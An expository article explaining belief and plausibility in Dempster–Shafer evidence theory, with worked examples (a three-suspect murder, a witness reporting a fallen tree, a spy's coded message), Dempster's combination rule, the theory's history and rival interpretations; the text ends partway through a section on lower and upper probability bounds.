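# Belief and Plausibility in Dempster–Shafer Theory

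## What are belief and plausibility, and how are they computed?

Dempster–Shafer theory, also called "evidence theory" or "the theory of belief functions", is a mathematical theory of evidence and uncertainty that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed mainly in the 1960s and 1970s. It gives each hypothesis two numbers, belief and plausibility, instead of a single probability. Belief is the total weight of evidence that implies the hypothesis, and plausibility is the total weight of evidence that does not contradict it. Engineers have used the theory to fuse sensor readings and track targets, and accountants have used it to weigh audit evidence. Some philosophers defend it as a model of how strongly a person should believe something on the evidence available.

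Belief and plausibility are each computed as a short sum. *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2021) includes a teaching example about a murder case that is small enough to work through by hand.

### The witness and the three suspects

Peter, John or Mary has committed a murder. A witness saw the murderer but is short-sighted and can report only that it was a man. The witness is drunk 20 per cent of the time, and reports made while drunk carry no information.

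The set {Peter, John, Mary} is the frame of discernment, the set of mutually exclusive possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. Every subset of the frame is a hypothesis. {Peter, John} is the hypothesis that a man did it, {Mary} is the hypothesis that Mary did it, and the whole frame is the hypothesis that one of the three did it, which is certain from the start. With three suspects there are eight subsets, including the empty set, which stands for the impossible. The word "discernment" is Shafer's, and it implies that the list of answers must be fine enough to distinguish the possibilities the evidence bears on. *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) gives the example of a burglary in which the evidence suggests an inside job, so Sherlock Holmes needs a frame that separates insiders from outsiders.

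What the testimony is worth depends on a second question, whether the witness was sober. If so (probability 0.8), the culprit is Peter or John. If not (probability 0.2), the testimony leaves all three suspects where they were. So 0.8 of the weight goes to {Peter, John} and 0.2 to the whole frame:

m({Peter, John}) = 0.8, m({Peter, John, Mary}) = 0.2.

The function m is a mass function. It divides a total evidential weight of 1 among sets of answers, giving none to the empty set. The mass m(B) is the weight that supports B but nothing more specific. A set with positive mass is called a focal set, and this example has two.

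The 0.2 does not go to Mary, though newcomers are often tempted to assign it to her, reasoning that if the witness is wrong about a man, the culprit must be a woman. A drunk witness isn't reliably wrong, so the report might still be true by luck. As Denœux (2010) puts it in *Theory of belief functions*, the testimony "does not accuse Mary at all". The 0.8 is therefore the probability that the report is good evidence, not the probability that it is true. It stays undivided on the pair of Peter and John because nothing in the testimony favours one over the other.

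More generally, each possible interpretation of the evidence ("sober" and "drunk" in the example) has a probability, and a compatibility relation links each interpretation to the answers that remain possible under it. Then m(B) is the total probability of the interpretations that leave open exactly the answers in B.

### The two sums

Belief, written Bel, adds up the masses of the focal sets that lie wholly inside a hypothesis. Plausibility, written Pl, adds up the masses of those that overlap it at all:

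Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all non-empty B with B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅

The hypothesis "a man did it" has a Bel of 0.8 because the focal set {Peter, John}, which has mass 0.8, lies inside it. The whole frame does not, because it includes Mary. The hypothesis has a Pl of 1 because both focal sets overlap it. Peter alone has a Bel of 0 because neither focal set fits inside {Peter}, and a Pl of 1 because both contain him. John's values are the same. Mary belongs only to the whole frame, which has mass 0.2, so her Bel is 0 and her Pl is 0.2.

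| Hypothesis | m | Bel | Pl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| John | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mary | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Peter or John (a man) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Peter or Mary | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| John or Mary | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Peter, John or Mary | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

*Introduction to the theory of belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) describes Bel(A) as the probability that the evidence implies A, and Pl(A) as the probability that A is consistent with the evidence. The underlying probabilities are assigned to interpretations of the evidence. For example, there is a 0.8 chance that the witness was sober, and if so, the testimony implies that a man did it. The 0.8 is therefore the probability that the testimony implies a man did it, not the probability that a man did it.

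The two functions are mirror images. A focal set either overlaps A or lies entirely inside not-A, and it cannot do both. The masses of the two kinds therefore add up to 1, which gives

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not-A).

Mary's plausibility is 0.2, which is 1 minus the 0.8 belief in a man, and a man's plausibility is 1 because no evidence supports Mary.

Bel(A) and Bel(not-A) need not add up to 1. For "a man" and "Mary" the sum is 0.8 + 0 = 0.8. For "Peter" and "not Peter" it is 0, since no focal set lies inside either. The sum falls short of 1 by the gap, Pl(A) − Bel(A), which is the total mass on focal sets that neither imply A nor rule it out. A hypothesis and its negation always have the same gap, which is 0.2 for "a man" and "Mary" and 1 for "Peter" and "not Peter".

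Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, compares belief with the usual probability calculation. In his example, a witness of reliability 0.7 says that a killer is male, and the two sexes seemed equally likely beforehand. The belief that the killer is male is 0.7, which comes from the testimony alone. The probability is 1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. The extra 0.15 comes from the prior of one half, which the calculation uses in the case where the witness is unreliable. Smets would allow that 0.15 only if someone had picked the killer at random from a population that was half male. A Bayesian, who accepts prior probabilities that express only opinion, will see no reason to leave it out. The arithmetic does not settle this disagreement, which is about whether to use such a prior.

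### Two extremes

If there is no witness, all the mass is assigned to the whole frame. Every hypothesis except the whole frame then has a Bel of 0, and every hypothesis except the impossible one has a Pl of 1. This is called the vacuous belief function, and it represents having no evidence.

The opposite extreme is a mass function whose focal sets are all single answers. Suppose the investigators discover that the three suspects drew lots to decide who would commit the murder. Each suspect now has a mass of 1/3. A single answer that overlaps a hypothesis also lies inside it, so the two sums run over the same sets and Bel equals Pl: 1/3 for each suspect, 2/3 for "a man". Such a belief function, often called "Bayesian", is additive and is an ordinary probability. In this sense, probability theory is a special case. The vacuous case also treats the suspects alike, but there the investigators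 have no evidence about anything, whereas the lottery gives them strong evidence about the chances.

Most evidence falls between these extremes. *Respecting evidence* (Smith, 2022), a philosopher's defence of belief functions, gives the example of learning only that the culprit is twice as likely to be male as female. Applied to the present frame, this evidence assigns a mass of 2/3 to {Peter, John} and 1/3 to {Mary}. The Bel and Pl that the culprit is a man are then both 2/3, while Peter has a Bel of 0 and a Pl of 2/3. A probability function would have to divide the 2/3 between Peter and John, and the evidence provides no basis for doing so.

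Smith thinks the common textbook description of belief functions as probabilities that fail to add up is correct but superficial, and the examples support him. Both the probability of a set and the belief in it are computed by adding up the masses of its subsets. But with belief functions, evidence can put mass directly on a set of several answers, which is why belief need not be additive.

### What every belief function must satisfy

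Belief is superadditive. If A and B have no answer in common, then

Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B).

Peter and John each have a belief of 0, while "Peter or John" has 0.8. Any focal set inside A or inside B is also inside "A or B", so its mass counts toward Bel(A or B). Bel(A or B) can also include mass from focal sets such as {Peter, John}, which fit inside the disjunction but not inside either part. Therefore Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B). We subtract Bel(A and B) because, if A and B overlap, a focal set inside both would otherwise count twice.

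The general condition extends this to any number of hypotheses. For three it reads

Bel(A or B or C) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) + Bel(C) − Bel(A and B) − Bel(A and C) − Bel(B and C) + Bel(A and B and C).

Because of the alternating signs, the right-hand side counts exactly once each piece of mass that lies inside at least one of the three hypotheses. The condition therefore means that belief in a disjunction is at least the total mass lying inside its individual parts, however many parts there are and however they overlap. A function is a belief function, meaning that it comes from some mass function, exactly when it satisfies these inequalities for every number of hypotheses, along with Bel(impossible) = 0 and Bel(frame) = 1.

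Satisfying the inequality for every two hypotheses does not make a function a belief function. *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (Dempster, 1967; reprinted in Yager and Liu, 2007, *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*) gives a counterexample. In it, each of the three suspects has a value of 0, each pair 1/2, and the whole frame 1. Every inequality for two hypotheses holds, but the condition for three fails when applied to the three pairs. Their disjunction is the whole frame, with value 1, and their overlaps all have value 0, so the condition would require 1 to be at least 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. Equivalently, each pair would need a mass of 1/2, so the frame would need a mass of −1/2 to bring the total to 1, and masses cannot be negative. Yet these values are the lowest probabilities consistent with knowing only that no suspect's probability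 exceeds one half, so lower bounds on a probability need not form a belief function.

Superadditivity also gives an argument for the vacuous function. Smets imagines three slips of paper, labelled A, B and C, each bearing a proposition you have not read. You know only that exactly one is true. By symmetry, you should give all three the same belief, α. Smets adds that you have no reason to believe "A or B" more than C, so "A or B" should also get α. But superadditivity requires "A or B" to get at least 2α, so α is 0 and all the mass is on the frame. No probability function can give A, B, C and "A or B" the same value, because the values for A, B and C must sum to 1. A Bayesian will reject Smets's claim about "A or B", because two slips seem more likely than one to include the true proposition. So the argument will mainly persuade people who already hold that belief needs evidence and that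 a count of slips is not evidence.

The mass function can be recovered from Bel by subtraction. The mass on {Peter, John} is the belief in the pair less the beliefs in its members: 0.8 − 0 − 0 = 0.8. In general

m(A) = the sum of (−1)^(|A| − |B|) Bel(B) over all B ⊆ A,

where |A| is the number of answers in A. Since Pl is 1 minus the belief in the negation, any one of m, Bel and Pl determines the other two. This holds for the functions taken whole, and it fails for the values at a single hypothesis. If the same witness, sober with the same probability, had named Peter, the masses would be 0.8 on {Peter} and 0.2 on the frame. "A man" would still have a Bel of 0.8 and a Pl of 1, though the case against Peter would be very different.

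This extra expressiveness requires more numbers. A mass function over three suspects has six free values, compared with two for a probability distribution. For ten suspects, it has 1,022, compared with 9. Smith replies that the burden is smaller than it looks because nearly all the masses are usually zero; the witness's testimony, for example, needed only one number.

### A second piece of evidence

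The investigators now find a blond hair. John and Mary are blond and Peter is not. The hair points to the murderer only if someone had cleaned the room before the crime, which has a probability of 0.6; otherwise it could have been there for weeks. On its own, this evidence assigns a mass of 0.6 to {John, Mary} and 0.4 to the whole frame.

Dempster's rule combines the two items of evidence. It pairs each focal set of the first with each focal set of the second and assigns the product of their masses to their intersection, the set of answers they share.

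| | Room cleaned (0.6): {John, Mary} | Not cleaned (0.4): whole frame |
|---|---|---|
| **Witness sober (0.8): {Peter, John}** | {John}: 0.48 | {Peter, John}: 0.32 |
| **Witness drunk (0.2): whole frame** | {John, Mary}: 0.12 | whole frame: 0.08 |

If the witness was sober and the room was clean, the culprit is a man and is blond, and that is John. As a formula,

m(A) = the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C with B ∩ C = A.

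Here every pair of focal sets shares at least one answer. If a pair shared none, the product of their masses would go to the empty set as conflict, and Dempster's rule would discard it and scale up the remaining masses.

The new masses go through the same two sums as before.

| Hypothesis | Bel, witness only | Pl, witness only | Bel, both items | Pl, both items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 1 |
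| Peter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mary | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A man | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| John or Mary | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Peter or Mary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.52 |

John's belief has risen from 0 to 0.48, although neither item on its own supports John in particular. Peter's plausibility has dropped to 0.40, the chance that the hair is irrelevant. Mary's belief and plausibility have not changed, since the hair neither excludes her nor singles her out. The last column is easy to check because, when there is no conflict, the plausibility of a single answer after combination is the product of its plausibilities under each item. This gives 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for Peter, 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for Mary and 1 × 1 = 1 for John.

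Items can be combined in any order with the same result, and combining with a vacuous belief function changes nothing. Repeating evidence, however, does change the result. If a second sober-or-drunk witness of the same quality also reports a man, the belief in a man rises from 0.8 to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. This is reasonable if the witnesses are independent, but wrong if the second is only repeating what the first said.

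So the rule requires the interpretations of the items of evidence to be independent. Whether the witness was sober must have no bearing on whether someone cleaned the room. If the witness was also the cleaner, and skips the cleaning when drunk, the product 0.8 × 0.6 is wrong. With the two separate probabilities held fixed, the chance of "sober and cleaned" could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the belief in John would change with it. Denœux points out that each way of assigning the joint probabilities gives its own rule of combination, but that in practice people can rarely specify them.

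Shafer recalls the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's complaint that Bayesian theory at least has formal methods for deciding whether data are independent, while Shafer offered only intuition. Shafer replied that Bayesian conditioning needs the same kind of intuitive judgement before those methods can be applied. That seems right about where the judgement enters, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether multiplication is justified for two particular reports.

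### Where the theory came from

Some of these calculations are much older than the theory. In 1699 George Hooper published the rule for two concurrent witnesses that gave 0.96 above. Jacob Bernoulli, in *Ars Conjectandi* (1713), discussed a man stabbed in a crowd and a suspect, Gracchus, who turns pale under questioning. The pallor proves guilt if it comes from a guilty conscience, but proves nothing if it comes from illness or cold. Yager and Liu cite the case as an early example of non-additive belief, since the pallor supports some belief in guilt but none in innocence.

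The modern theory began in statistics. R. A. Fisher had proposed a "fiducial" argument, meant to give probabilities for an unknown quantity from data and a statistical model, without prior probabilities. It worked at best for continuous data and led to inconsistencies. Dempster, at Harvard, looked for a version that would also handle counts, and found that it gave a pair of numbers. In a 1966 paper he considered n draws from a population, T of them of a certain type. The lower probability that the next draw is of that type is T/(n + 1), and the upper probability is (T + 1)/(n + 1). If 7 of 10 draws are of that type, these are 7/11 and 8/11. With no draws they are 0 and 1, the vacuous case, and the gap between them narrows as n grows.

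In his 1967 paper, Dempster left out the statistics. He started from a probability on one space and a "multivalued mapping" that links each of its points to a set of points in another space. The lower probability of a hypothesis is the probability of the points whose sets lie inside it, and the upper probability is the probability of the points whose sets overlap it. If the first space is {sober, drunk} and the second is the set of suspects, these are the Bel and Pl computed above. The paper also contains the rule of combination. *Upper and Lower Probabilities Generated by a Random Closed Interval* (Dempster, 1968) treats the case in which the sets are intervals of numbers and illustrates it with inference about an unknown proportion.

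Shafer took Dempster's course at Harvard in 1971 and spent that summer studying the articles. He was interested in the calculus apart from its statistical use, and thought it could be applied to testimony, clues and other everyday evidence. In his 1973 doctoral dissertation he renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief". As Shafer remembers it, the plan was "to surrender the word probability to the objective concept" and build a separate theory of belief alongside it. His book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* followed in 1976, and most of the present vocabulary comes from it. The book defines belief functions by their own axioms, the inequalities of the previous pages, without deriving them from an underlying probability, so Shafer changed the theory's foundation as well as its terms. According to Yager and Liu, the older terms "lower probability" and "upper probability" had led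 to some confusion with other theories that used the same words.

The joint name came last, when the computer scientist Jeff Barnett used "Dempster–Shafer" at a 1981 artificial intelligence conference in Vancouver. Shafer reports that Barnett apologised for years afterwards for not putting Shafer's name first. Smets traces the label to a 1984 paper by Jean Gordon and Edward Shortliffe, but Barnett's use is earlier. Artificial intelligence researchers were then looking for ways to build uncertainty into expert systems, and they took up the theory quickly.

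Smets came to think that the name "Dempster–Shafer theory" led to errors because it covered at least five models: one in which Bel is a lower probability, Dempster's model, the "theory of hints", one in which Bel is the probability that the evidence proves the hypothesis, and Smets's own transferable belief model, in which the masses are parts of a person's belief and need no underlying probability. He complained that people who treat these as one theory apply Dempster's rule where nothing justifies it. In their foreword to the Yager and Liu volume, Dempster and Shafer conceded that confusion over the interpretation persisted. But they wrote that Smets had tried to distance the theory from probability, whereas they had long thought it best regarded as a way of using probability. The static formulas are nearly the same in all five models. Smets observed that the models differ mostly in how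 they update the numbers when new information arrives.

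## What does each number say about the evidence?

Shafer interprets both numbers as measures of support. Bel(A) is how far the evidence goes towards establishing A, and Pl(A) is 1 minus how far it goes towards establishing not-A. On this support reading, neither number estimates how likely A is.

When Shafer spent the academic year 1978–79 at Stanford, the psychologists Amos Tversky and David Krantz, both experts on the theory of measurement, pressed him to say what his theory measures the strength of evidence against. Bayesians already compared evidence with urns of known composition and coins of known bias, so a probability of 0.7 for rain means that the evidence for rain is as strong as the evidence that a ball drawn from an urn will be red when 70 per cent of the balls are red. Shafer answered with a scale of witnesses of known reliability and, for more complicated evidence, a scale of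 messages in random codes. Chance determines what is true in the urn example, but in Shafer's standard cases, as Laskey (2013) explains in *Belief in Belief Functions*, it determines what the evidence means.

### Betty and the tree

Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, part of a journal debate about what the numbers mean, gives the simplest case. Betty tells Shafer that a tree has fallen on his car. In his experience, witnesses like her are reliable 90 per cent of the time. Here "reliable" means that whatever the witness says is true, while an unreliable witness may say something true or false.

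The frame has two answers, "fell" and "did not fall". If Betty is reliable, only "fell" remains possible. If she is unreliable, both answers do. So the masses are

m({fell}) = 0.9, m({fell, did not fall}) = 0.1,

and the two sums give

| Hypothesis | Bel | Pl |
|---|---|---|
| A tree fell on the car | 0.9 | 1 |
| No tree fell on the car | 0 | 0.1 |

The 0.9 is the chance that Betty's testimony establishes that a tree fell. The 0 means that her testimony gives no reason to think the car is unharmed, even if she is unreliable. "Did not fall" still has a plausibility of 0.1, the chance that her testimony does not rule it out, so the 0 does not mean that Shafer is certain a tree fell.

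As with the drunk witness, an unreliable report gives no evidence either way. If Betty instead always said the opposite of the truth when she was unreliable, the remaining 0.1 would go to "did not fall", and Bel and Pl for "fell" would both be 0.9.

The same scale can measure other kinds of evidence, and Shafer mentions a handshake, a well-kept financial ledger and a vivid memory. To judge how much support a ledger gives, he would think of past items of evidence that he had equal reason to trust and ask how often they proved reliable. Those items concerned all sorts of questions. Similarly, none of the earlier witnesses in Betty's class had said anything about a tree on Shafer's car.

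### The randomly coded message

A witness is either reliable or not, but other evidence, such as a measurement, an apparent erasure in a document, or a burst of static, might mean any of several things. Shafer uses a longer story for this kind of evidence.

Betty knows the true answer to some question. She chooses any set L of possible answers that includes the true one and gives it to Sally. Sally draws a code at random from a list, independently of L, and uses it to turn L into a message M. We receive M and know which codes were on the list and the probability of each, but not which one Sally drew.

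So we decode M with every code in turn. Let Γ(c) be the set of answers that comes out when we use code c. If Sally used c, then L was Γ(c), and since L contains the true answer, the true answer is in Γ(c). Whenever Γ(c) lies wholly inside a hypothesis A, then, Sally's having used c implies A. Adding up the probabilities of all such codes gives

Bel(A) = the total probability of the codes c with Γ(c) ⊆ A.

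If Γ(c) merely overlaps A, Sally's having used c is consistent with A, and so

Pl(A) = the total probability of the codes c with Γ(c) ∩ A ≠ ∅.

The mass m(B) is the total probability of the codes that decode M to exactly B, so belief and plausibility are the same two sums as before. A code that turns M into nonsense cannot be the one Sally used, so we drop it and scale up the probabilities of the rest.

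In a small example from Laskey, a spy tries to find out whether the enemy will attack at dawn. She may learn that it will, learn that it will not, or fail to find out. She reports in one of two codes, the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

| What the spy learned | First code (1/3) | Second code (2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy will attack | APPLE | APPLE |
| The enemy will not attack | CHERRY | BANANA |
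| She could not find out | BANANA | CHERRY |

The message is BANANA, which means "no attack" under the second code and "the spy could not find out" under the first. "No attack" therefore has a Bel of 2/3 and a Pl of 1, while "attack" has a Bel of 0 and a Pl of 1/3. If the message had been CHERRY, the two meanings would have been reversed, and "no attack" would have had a Bel of only 1/3. APPLE means "attack" under both codes, so it would have given "attack" a Bel of 1. Betty's report about the tree is also a message of this kind, since her words mean what they seem to mean under one code and nothing under another.

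Laskey shows that the probability that the spy learned there would be no attack depends on how likely that was before any message arrived. Suppose she was *a* times as likely to learn this as to find out nothing. By Bayes's theorem, BANANA changes those odds from *a* : 1 to 2*a* : 1. The probability is then 2/3 only if *a* is 1. If *a* is 4 it is 8/9, and if *a* is 1/4 it is 1/3. Bel is 2/3 in every case, because Shafer still believes the original probabilities of the codes after he has seen the message. He describes this as being in the spirit of Fisher's fiducial argument. *Belief functions* (Denœux, 2013) first describes m(A) as "the chance that the original message was" A, which needs care because it comes close to treating the 2/3 as the probability that the spy learned of no attack. It then describes m(A) as the probability of knowing only that the answer lies in A.

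Laskey then changes one entry in the first code, so that BANANA can mean either "the enemy will not attack" or "she could not find out". When BANANA arrives, the second code still implies that there will be no attack and the first still leaves both answers open, so every Bel and Pl is unchanged. But the Bayesian odds rise from 2*a* : 1 to 3*a* : 1. A spy who had learned that there would be no attack would now send BANANA under either code, so BANANA is stronger evidence that she learned this. A Bayesian who keeps *a* fixed therefore cannot treat the two cases alike.

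Laskey leaves the reader to decide which treatment is right, and the answer depends on what Bel is for. If it measures the total probability of the meanings that would prove there is no attack, the two cases are equal, but if it is supposed to reflect everything the message tells us about the spy, it misses something. Laskey also complains that Shafer defends the step from code probabilities to beliefs only by appeal to intuition. That complaint seems fair, since a standard case can serve as a scale only for people who agree about what to conclude from it.

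### Provability, knowing and hints

Other researchers reached the same quantities through logic. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks, calls them "probabilities of provability". Pearl (1990), *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, starts with a collection of logical theories, each a set of axioms with a probability attached, and the probabilities add up to 1. Bel(A) is the total probability of the theories from which A follows. In Betty's case there are two theories. One includes the axiom "what Betty says is true" and has probability 0.9; the other lacks that axiom and has probability 0.1. "A tree fell" follows from the first, and "no tree fell" follows from neither. A statement and its negation can both have a belief of 0, since many theories prove neither.

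*Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1999) reproduces an example from Pearl's 1988 book in which someone would want to know both numbers. A school must draw up a timetable of teachers, topics, rooms and time slots, with constraints on who can teach what and when. One teacher announces that, for medical reasons, there is an 80 per cent chance that she will be unable to teach on Mondays and Thursdays. This puts a mass of 0.8 on the smaller set of timetables that work without her on those days, and 0.2 on the original set. A colleague asks, "What are the chances that I will be able to teach mathematics?" The answer is Pl, the probability that at least one workable timetable allows it. When he asks about the chances of being forced to teach on Tuesday evening, the answer is Bel, the probability that every workable timetable requires it.

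Suppose every timetable in the smaller set puts her colleague on Tuesday evening, but only half of those in the original set do. Then the Bel of his teaching on Tuesday evening is 0.8 and the Pl is 1. Treating the timetables within each set as equally likely would give a probability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. But if he hates Tuesdays and will avoid the slot whenever there is an alternative, he needs the 0.8, which is the probability that there is none. Pearl thinks we usually want the probability that a statement is true, but accepts that this case is an exception.

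Enrique Ruspini's *Epistemic Logics, Probability, and the Calculus of Evidence* (1987) uses the logic of knowledge instead, and interprets Bel(p) as the probability that you know p. As Smets explains the idea, the possible states of affairs fall into three groups: those in which you know p, those in which you know not-p, and those in which you know neither. The probabilities of these groups are Bel(p), Bel(not-p), and the gap between Bel(p) and Pl(p), and they add up to 1. For Betty, they are 0.9, 0 and 0.1.

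Besides these three numbers, Ruspini's model contains a joint probability distribution over Betty's reliability, what she says and whether a tree fell. Shafer thinks most of this distribution is fiction, because no evidence bears on how often trees fall on his car or how often Betty would say so. Ruspini and two colleagues, John Lowrance and Thomas Strat, replied with a story about a statistician who observes many witnesses like Betty giving testimony like hers. The statistician records whether each witness was reliable, and therefore whether the testimony proved its claim, but never whether a tree had fallen. Shafer saw no reason to keep records that way, but he was willing to use the story as another standard case to compare evidence with.

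Kohlas and Monney (1995), in *A mathematical theory of hints*, keep Dempster's original structure but rename its parts. A hint consists of a question, the possible interpretations of the information, their probabilities, and the answers that each interpretation leaves open. An interpretation supports a hypothesis if every answer it leaves open belongs to that hypothesis. The total probability of the supporting interpretations is the "degree of support". According to Smets, they chose that term over "belief" to avoid suggesting that the number is personal. Unlike Smets, they begin with the hint and derive the number from it.

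### Once or many times

Shafer accepts Pearl's arithmetic but is uneasy about the phrase "probability of provability". People generally take a probability of 0.9 to mean that an event happens about nine times in ten when the situation repeats. If Shafer keeps drawing witnesses from Betty's class, nine in ten will be reliable, but nine in ten will not prove that a tree fell on his car, because he hopes that "they will not always tell me that a tree fell on my car". The 0.9 is a frequency of reliability, and it becomes a degree of belief about a tree only because of what Betty said on this occasion.

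He calls such a link between the evidence and the answers a transitory compatibility relation. It holds for the present case but not for the other cases that supplied the frequency. A permanent compatibility relation holds every time. The simplest example is a known chance that decides the answer, as when three murder suspects draw lots to choose the killer. Chance may also settle only part of the answer. Suppose a coin decides whether the killer will be Mary or one of the two men, and if it picks the men, they choose between themselves in a way nobody knows. If we could rerun this plot many times, a man would be the killer in about half of the runs, so the Bel of 0.5 that the killer is a man would match a real frequency. Peter's Bel of 0 and Pl of 0.5 would be lower and upper limits on how often he is the killer.

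Whether Bel equals Pl does not show which kind of link the numbers are based on. If every code on Sally's list decodes M to a different single answer, the belief function is additive, so Bel equals Pl. But the link is still transitory, because Betty's next message will be about something else.

Shafer thinks the most useful applications of the theory involve transitory links. He writes that Dempster's rule is not appropriate for combining belief functions if more than one of them is based on a permanent link, because chance cannot determine the same answer twice.

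In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl rejected all of this. He replied that the question is whether a proof exists given Betty's actual testimony, since nobody samples witnesses in the hope of proving that a tree fell on a car. The existence of such a proof is a genuine random event. We could observe its frequency only with a large pool of witnesses who told the same story, but we can calculate it from how often witnesses are reliable.

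He also found the distinction too vague to use, and tried three definitions of "transitory". If it means that the link depends on the content of the testimony, then most of his counterexamples to the theory involve transitory links, and Shafer cannot set them aside. If it means that the link varies at random, he could easily add randomness to those examples without removing the problem. If it means that nothing about the link is permanent, then hardly any link qualifies. Even Betty's has a permanent part, since her being unreliable is compatible with a fallen tree whatever she says. He invited Shafer to supply a precise test.

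Pearl and Shafer disagree less on the first point than they seem to. Pearl's calculation works if witnesses who report a fallen tree are reliable as often as witnesses in general. If unreliable people are especially likely to report fallen trees, fewer than 90 per cent of those who report one will be reliable, and Bel will be higher than the frequency with which the proof exists. Shafer has no evidence about this, so he keeps the 0.9. He is entitled to say that 0.9 is the reliability of this kind of evidence and that he knows nothing about this case that would make him revise it. That is a weaker claim than that 0.9 is the frequency of some event, but it is enough for the support reading. Pearl's second point is harder to answer. Shafer's examples make the contrast clear at the extremes, but he gives no test for cases in between, and someone deciding whether to use Dempster's rule would need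 one.

### Plausible is not the same as supported

A proposition can have a high Pl without any evidence for it, whereas calling a theory plausible in ordinary English suggests that it has some support. Before Betty spoke, the belief function was vacuous, so "a tree fell on the car" and "no tree fell on the car" both had a plausibility of 1. Her testimony left the first at 1 and reduced the second to 0.1.

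Smets describes Bel as the amount of *justified* support for a hypothesis and Pl as the most *potential* support it could have. His example continues the case of the witness, reliable with probability 0.7, who says that a killer was male. Suppose the only male suspects are Phil and Tom. The pair has a mass of 0.7 and the whole frame has the remaining 0.3, so Tom has a Bel of 0 and a Pl of 1. If we then learn that Phil is not the killer, the 0.7 that supported "Phil or Tom" now supports Tom, and his Bel rises to 0.7. That support would have gone to Phil if we had learned instead that Tom was not the killer.

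The same mass counts towards the plausibility of both men, although it could never end up supporting both. This is why plausibilities often add up to more than 1, and why a suspect can have a plausibility of 1 without a strong case against him. If a crime in a town of ten thousand people leaves no clues, every resident has a plausibility of 1.

A low plausibility means that there is evidence against the hypothesis A, since Pl(A) is 1 − Bel(not-A) and can be low only if there is support for not-A. A high Bel(A) means that there is evidence for A. A low Bel(A) means only that evidence for A is missing, and a high Pl(A) means only that evidence against A is missing.

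### Four pairs and the gap

When a question has two answers, A and not-A, Bel(A) and Pl(A) determine all the masses. Bel(A) is the mass supporting A, 1 − Pl(A) is the mass against A, and the gap, Pl(A) − Bel(A), is the mass that supports neither answer over the other. The table shows four possible states of the evidence about the tree.

| Bel and Pl for "a tree fell" | For | Against | Gap | Evidence that would produce it |
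|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Nobody has said anything about the car |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | A film crew tossed a fair coin to decide whether to drop a tree on the car, and we have not heard the result |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A witness who is reliable half the time says that no tree fell |
| 0.9 and 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | Betty says that a tree fell |

No single number distinguishes all four rows. Bel is 0 in both the first and third rows, so it cannot distinguish having no evidence from having evidence against the claim. Pl is 1 in both the first and last rows, so it does not reflect Betty's evidence. The midpoint of Bel and Pl is 0.5 in both of the first two rows, although we know nothing in the first and know the exact chance in the second. The evidence divides into three parts that add up to 1, so it takes two numbers to specify all three.

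A Bayesian who says 0.5 in both of the first two cases can still distinguish them by how much further information would change the 0.5. A report about the local weather, for example, would matter a good deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second. Belief functions include this difference in the description of the present evidence, before any further information arrives. Shafer thinks this way of representing ignorance, with zero belief on both sides of a question, is one reason his book attracted readers.

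In terms of the coded message, the gap between belief and plausibility is the probability of the codes under which the message proves neither A nor not-A. It is not a margin of error, because it is still 0.1 even if the 0.9 for Betty's reliability is exact. It also doesn't measure how uncertain the answer is, since the film crew's coin leaves the answer as uncertain as possible with no gap.

The gap also describes a single hypothesis, not the evidence as a whole. After the short-sighted witness reports seeing a man, "a man did it" has a gap of 0.2, but "Peter did it" has a gap of 1, the same as before there was any witness. The testimony is good evidence about the murder and counts heavily against Mary, but it does not help decide between Peter and everyone else. So when a question has more than two possible answers, a hypothesis can have a gap of 1 even when there is quite a lot of evidence.

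The gap comes closest to measuring how much evidence there is, at least when all the evidence points one way. In *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, Curley (2007) distinguishes the balance of the evidence, which likelihoods capture, from its weight, which support captures. Curley had people assess one to three pieces of evidence in imaginary legal cases, and chose the law because justification matters there. Shafer's 1976 book defines weight exactly for evidence like Betty's. If an item gives A a belief of p and leaves the rest uncommitted, its weight is −log(1 − p), the negative logarithm of the gap. When independent items support the same hypothesis, their gaps multiply, so their weights add.

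With natural logarithms, Betty's testimony has a weight of about 2.3. A second, equally reliable independent witness doubles this to 4.6 and reduces the gap from 0.1 to 0.01. A witness who is reliable only half the time contributes about 0.7. Three such witnesses together leave a gap of 0.125, so they support a fallen tree slightly less than Betty does alone.

The gap between belief and plausibility can be small even when there is little evidence, however. The film crew's single coin toss reduces the gap to zero, and rescaling after a conflict also narrows it.

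## Are they lower and upper bounds on an unknown probability?

Many people first learn of Bel and Pl as the two ends of an interval. On this bounds reading, a Bel of 0.8 and a Pl of 1 for "a man did it" mean that the hypothesis has an unknown probability between 0.8 and 1.

There is a theorem behind this. Take all the probability functions that give every hypothesis at least as much as Bel does. None of them can give a hypothesis A more than Pl(A), because at least Bel(not-A) has to go to not-A and Pl(A) is what remains. Together these functions make up the credal set of the belief function. The theorem, which appears in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018), is that for every hypothesis A

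Bel(A) = the lowest value of P(A) over all P in the credal set
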